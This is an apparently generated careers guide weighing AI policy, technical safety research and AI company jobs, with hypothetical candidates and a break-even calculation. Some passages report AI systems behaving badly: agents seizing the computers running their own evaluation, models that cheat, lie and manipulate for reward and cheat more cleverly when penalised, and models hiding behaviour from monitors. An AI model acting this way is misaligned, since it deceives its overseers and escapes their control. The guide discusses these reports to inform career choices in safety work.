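A policy window is a short period in which a stalled proposal can pass. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, which left no time to build a career in surveillance law first. The biosecurity specialists whom governments consulted during COVID-19 had already been working on pandemics for years.

Policy careers take a long time to build, but the most important decisions about AI may come soon. 80,000 Hours advises people who expect those decisions within three to five years to focus on AI earlier than they otherwise would, in time to be useful when the decisions are made.

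| Route | Approximate time needed | Date reached from a January 2027 start |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional intern to influential policy role | 2–3 years, for a strong performer | 2029–2030 |
| UK graduate scheme to Grade 7 | 4 years | 2031 |
| PhD before a first policy job | 6 years or more | 2033 or later |
| UK graduate scheme to senior civil service | 15 years | 2042 |

On these figures, Congress is the only route in the table that reliably meets the earlier date, so 80,000 Hours recommends congressional jobs to people in a hurry. It also prefers short or part-time master's degrees to law degrees and PhDs, and suggests fellowships that place people directly in policy jobs.

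This is in some tension with 80,000 Hours' advice to beginners, which is to avoid "tunnel vision" on AI and take whichever job teaches them most about policy. It still thinks building general career capital is worth some time unless a person is confident that AI matching human abilities is fairly likely by 2027. It also believes people overestimate how long it takes to become useful. A reasonable compromise is to take a general job with a member of Congress who sits on a relevant committee.

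A new president takes office in January 2029 and will choose new political appointees, many of them from Congress and think tanks. Someone who starts working in either in 2027 will have two years to become known to the people who will be hiring.

Fellowships are the quickest way into policy work for people with technical backgrounds. The Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in emerging technology in government and think tanks, and TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. 80,000 Hours recommends both for quick entry, but gives no figures on how many fellows stay in policy or reach influential jobs. Applicants can ask each programme what its fellows were doing two years after they finished. Even a high success rate may not show that a fellowship helped, because selective programmes pick people who might have done well anyway.

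The American Association for the Advancement of Science runs an older programme for scientists with PhDs and experienced engineers with master's degrees. 80,000 Hours thinks people with science PhDs should consider it ahead of applying to Congress directly. The programme pays a stipend of $75,000 to $100,000 for a year in Congress and also places fellows in agencies.

### Two invented candidates

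Dana, a hypothetical candidate, is a US citizen who has just finished a computer science degree, has no party ties and can move to Washington. Congress is probably her best first step if she is happy to work for one of the parties. Few people with technical backgrounds apply there, so she has an advantage with the committees that handle AI. If she is a Democrat, she should apply now, while new members are filling their offices.

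Her main alternative is Tech Force, which pays far better and doesn't tie her to a party. But she would spend two years building software and might learn little about how policy is made. If she chooses Congress and is still mostly answering phones at the end of 2028, she should consider a short master's degree, a fellowship or a think tank.

Ravi is an Indian citizen with a PhD in machine learning, living in the United States on a visa. He can't get a security clearance and is ineligible for most federal jobs. The science association's fellowship would suit his training but only takes US citizens. He should start with think tanks and research nonprofits, where his doctorate meets the usual degree requirement and he could also do technical governance work. Before applying, he should ask each employer whether it will sponsor his visa.

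He has less evidence that he can write for policymakers, so he should publish two or three short analyses and send them to researchers whose judgement he trusts. He could also consider Britain, where many civil service posts are open to Commonwealth citizens who have the right to work there. With his expertise, he could apply directly for a specialist job instead of starting on a graduate scheme.

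## Choosing between policy, technical research and AI company jobs

Someone like Ravi, with a doctorate in machine learning, could do safety research at a nonprofit or an AI company instead of working in policy. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours gave nine reasons for ranking AI governance above technical research. The reasons, some of which have held up much better than others, concern the demand for people, how neglected the field is, the range of risks it covers, and the need for rules even if technical research succeeds.

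### The reasons for ranking governance first

80,000 Hours pointed to the growth in policy jobs, governments' apparent readiness to act, experts' increasing enthusiasm for technical governance, and the many people with technical track records moving into the field. It also thought governance staff inside AI companies could play critical roles.

Governments turned out to be less ready than they looked. The same post cited President Biden's executive order on AI and SB 1047, a safety bill that California's legislature had just passed, as promising signs. The governor vetoed the bill a month later, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal hiring then collapsed. CAISI, the US government's main AI agency, runs on about $15 million a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Britain spends something like 50 times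 as much relative to the size of its economy. People with technical skills are still in short supply, but it is now hard to argue that the number of openings favours a generalist who wants a federal job.

Neglect is a weak reason to choose governance over technical research. 80,000 Hours called governance the less developed field, and said that industry lobbying against safety rules might create a need for more advocates. That lobbying has continued. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, says Anthropic pushed a federal bill in autumn 2026 that would make it harder to stop dangerous training runs. But AI in general is no longer a neglected political subject. 80,000 Hours thinks it was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash that won Democrats the midterms. And 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* calls technical research "highly neglected overall" too.

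Governance covers more kinds of risk than technical research. Rules can address terrorists' use of AI to make bioweapons, regimes' use of it to entrench their power, and the possible suffering of digital minds. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that dangers like these outweighed the danger of AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended. Events in 2026 drew attention back to unintended goals. In the Hugging Face hack, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. Technical research deals directly with that problem, but making AI obedient would not stop a government from using it for surveillance.

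The argument for rules has held up best. 80,000 Hours argued that companies might not apply a safety breakthrough consistently unless they were required to, and that good decisions about the pace of development could allow more time for research. In 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training project after finding that its Astra model was alarmingly good at hacking. It later released Astra, although its tests couldn't prove whether the model was safe. A law could have made OpenAI wait for proof of safety. Wiblin doubts that Congress has the votes to pass tough rules over a presidential veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives.

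The Astra case also shows why 80,000 Hours was right to add that research would still be the best option for many people if it suited them. Requiring proof of safety does little more than cause delay if nobody knows how to produce that proof.

### The case for technical research

Paul Christiano has worked in both technical research and government. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and later headed safety at the agency now called CAISSI. In lectures in November 2026, he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks no available fix is reliable yet. Regulators can order companies to solve this problem, but technical researchers still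 have to find the solution.

Ajeya Cotra, known for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to have AI do more and more of their safety work. She argues that researchers need better ways to limit what a model can do, shape its goals and understand its internal workings before anyone can trust the AI's work. Without them, people must either check everything, which slows the work down, or give the models enough power to take over.

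Research has also become easier to start. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Wiblin that safety work used to mean frustrating theory with little feedback, but that there are now many concrete projects for people with all sorts of skills. Karnofsky has a personal interest in Anthropic's success because he is married to its president, who owns shares in the company, according to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Still, prospective researchers can test his claim fairly easily by trying one of these projects.

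Another advantage is that research results are easier to check than the effects of policy. A researcher can train a model to misbehave, see whether a monitoring tool catches it, and let other people repeat the experiment, but nobody can rerun a vote in Congress to see what difference one staffer made. This advantage shrinks as models get better at hiding bad behaviour. Wiblin warns that safety tests already risk misleading the public, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning will probably stop working unless companies make a big effort to preserve it.

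On the policy side, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it (*The Problem*). The disagreement is largely about whether safety methods can improve fast enough without a slowdown. Someone who thinks they can has good reason to choose research, while someone who doesn't should lean towards policy only if they also think governments can be persuaded to impose a slowdown. Christiano, despite his research background, thinks the world should probably slow down now.

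Research jobs are hard to get too, partly because there aren't enough experienced managers. The work can also backfire. Christiano's technique made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably sped up the field.

### Technical governance as a middle option

American chip export controls show why technical governance is needed. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain performance level. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the limit. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close another loophole, which let companies use restricted chips remotely through cloud services.

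80,000 Hours uses the example to argue that agreeing on a goal is easier than writing rules that work, and that policymakers need people who understand the technology well enough to write them. The cloud loophole complicates this argument. Chinese companies could still rent the restricted chips in foreign data centres in autumn 2026, many months after the House vote. Engineers could have anticipated Nvidia's redesign, but getting a bill through the rest of the legislative process after a lopsided House vote is ordinary political work.

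Verification is a clearer case of a technical bottleneck. If the United States and China agreed to stop training more powerful models, each would need to know that the other was complying. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a British company that builds tools for this. Its pilot repeats a data centre's work on a separate server and checks that the approved model accounts for all the network traffic. That could let countries keep using existing models while they paused the training of new ones. Milton estimates that only about 50 engineers in the world work on the problem, and says that if a deal came next month, the only option would be to shut down data centres. He has an obvious interest in more funding for the field, but with so few people in it, one more good engineer could make a noticeable difference.

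A bachelor's degree in computer science is often enough to be useful in Washington, and one widely read analysis of a specific question can establish someone as an expert. Policy jobs pay much less than jobs at AI companies, and the gap widens with seniority. Some also involve much more writing and talking than building.

Some people in the field argue that building measurement tools does more good than alignment research or direct policy work. They say alignment researchers inside companies are still subject to commercial pressure, while engineers who move into politics give up their main advantage. Better measurement changes what everyone else can do. For example, infrared imaging made methane leaks visible from space, which led the European Union to require satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports. AI developers are now expected to test their models under European and Californian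 laws, but without standard tests they largely decide how to measure themselves.

This is a good argument for doing more measurement, but a weaker one for ranking it above everything else, because measurement constrains a company only when somebody has the power to demand the results and act on them. Scientists have measured the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere continuously since 1958, and the level is still rising. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted much of the resulting report.

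### Jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours' recommendation on working at a frontier AI company is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours favours jobs in safety research and information security, and some in governance. It advises against work that makes models more powerful, and against sales, marketing, fundraising and most other business jobs, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership.

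The main attraction of AI company jobs for safety researchers is access to stronger models and more computing power than they could get elsewhere. Good practices can also spread from one company to others. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that tied its development of more capable models to safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies within a year or so.

Jobs at AI companies build excellent career capital and can lead back to government. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*. But governments and independent auditors may be wary of someone with a financial stake in a company they oversee. Anyone who plans to move into policy later should find out how soon they could sell their shares.

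The main objection to AI company jobs is that most of them help to build dangerous systems sooner. People sometimes answer that if they turned the job down, someone else would take it. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing because a company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best, and a better employee does more harm if the work is harmful.

Critics within effective altruism think 80,000 Hours has been far too willing to send people to AI companies. They argue that much of the safety work there has helped the companies ship products, and that respected governance staff have led the public and academics to trust the companies more than they should. One critic noticed that three of the top five listings on the job board were at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind while a popular 80,000 Hours video was sending new people to the board. 80,000 Hours replied that it doesn't list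 jobs that advance AI capabilities at these companies, that a listing isn't an endorsement of the employer, and that since 2024 it had limited OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work.

That reply addresses the most harmful jobs but not the problem of credibility. A company can point to its excellent safety team whether or not executives listen to the team. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but reportedly didn't provide it. Several senior safety staff left in 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

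People around 80,000 Hours have close ties to the AI industry. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described moving from 80,000 Hours' largest funder to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the whole effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies. These ties are a reason to get a second opinion from someone with no friends or investments in the industry, though they don't make the advice wrong.

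### Speaking up, leaving or founding something

80,000 Hours became more critical of AI company jobs in autumn 2026. Wiblin made a "plea for all staff at AI companies" to reconsider whether their current job was their best opportunity, and to move if it wasn't. He noted that many technical staff, including Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, thought companies might be able to hand AI research over to AI entirely as early as 2027. Wiblin thinks this makes helping to advance capabilities worse, and that staff have less and less time to organise as a group.

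He also called "being a pain in the ass" to AI companies a legitimate and underrated career. Investigators can uncover misconduct, subject experts can explain it to journalists and politicians, and campaigners can keep public attention on it. Companies compete fiercely for talent, so they want to look like good employers. Staff at OpenAI have won some commitments from the company by raising concerns about its political activities.

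Speaking up carries risks, as Wiblin's examples show. OpenAI had just fired three safety researchers on evidence he considered somewhere between weak and nonexistent. OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. He also said Google DeepMind had staff sign contracts that barred them from ever criticising Google.

Leaving can attract far more attention. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). The post had 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a company builds a model's basic abilities, and 80,000 Hours tells people to avoid that kind of work. Taking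 such a job in order to resign later would be a mistake, because few resignations get this much attention and the harm from the work comes before the resignation.

The advice to use influence inside an AI company makes most sense for people who already have it. If AI takes over much of the research, companies will depend less on their researchers, so researchers will have less bargaining power. A newcomer who joins in 2027 could spend the most important months learning the job.

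Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, would like more people to found organisations instead. He points out that the US has one agency to regulate aviation safety and another to investigate crashes, while for advanced AI "most of the institutions that need to exist don't exist". He wants independent groups to evaluate models, investigate accidents and verify companies' safety claims. Others could specialise, for example in testing whether models lie or pursue hidden goals. Muehlhauser says many such projects could get substantial funding, but too few people are willing to build them.

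He is an unusually reliable source on the funding because he helps decide who gets it, but a less reliable one on how much these groups would achieve. American crash investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, while a new nonprofit would depend on companies' cooperation, much as METR did at Anthropic. Founding such a group would suit someone who has managed people and can cope with a high chance of failure, but most new graduates would learn more by joining one.

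### A break-even calculation

Suppose Ravi thinks he has a 50% chance of getting a good research job if he spends the next few years trying, and a 10% chance of getting an influential policy job. If failure is worth nothing in either case, the policy job must do five times as much good to be the better bet:

0.5 × value of research job = 0.1 × value of policy job

A technical governance job that he had a 30% chance of getting would need to do only about 1.7 times as much good as the research job. All of these numbers are invented, and the answer for the policy job changes a lot with the assumptions:

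| Assumption | How many times as much good the policy job must do |
|---|---|
| Original example | 5 |
| Failing at policy still leads to a job worth 30% of the research job | 2.3 |
| Ravi would be 50% more productive than his peers in research | 7.5 |
| Ravi would be 50% more productive than his peers in policy | 3.3 |
| Policy work does harm 40% of the time | 25 |
| Policy work does harm 40% of the time, and research 20% | 15 |

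The rows on personal fit start with the value of each job when done by an average person, then adjust it for Ravi. Good fit would probably also improve his odds of being hired, which would move the answer further in the same direction. In the rows on harm, mistakes are again assumed to be as large as successes, which cuts the value of the policy work to a fifth. Doubts about whether a policy is beneficial can therefore matter more than the odds of getting the job.

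The fallback also matters a lot. Someone who fails to get an influential government job may still have a useful career in a think tank, whereas several years on a failed campaign may not lead to a useful career at all. Ravi should work out what he would be doing in 2030 if each plan failed.

He doesn't need to settle any of this before applying. His odds of being hired matter when pursuing one option rules out another, as a long training programme would, but most applications take days. If he applies for research, technical governance and policy jobs at the same time, he can see which offers he gets instead of guessing, and then compare only how much good he would do in each job.
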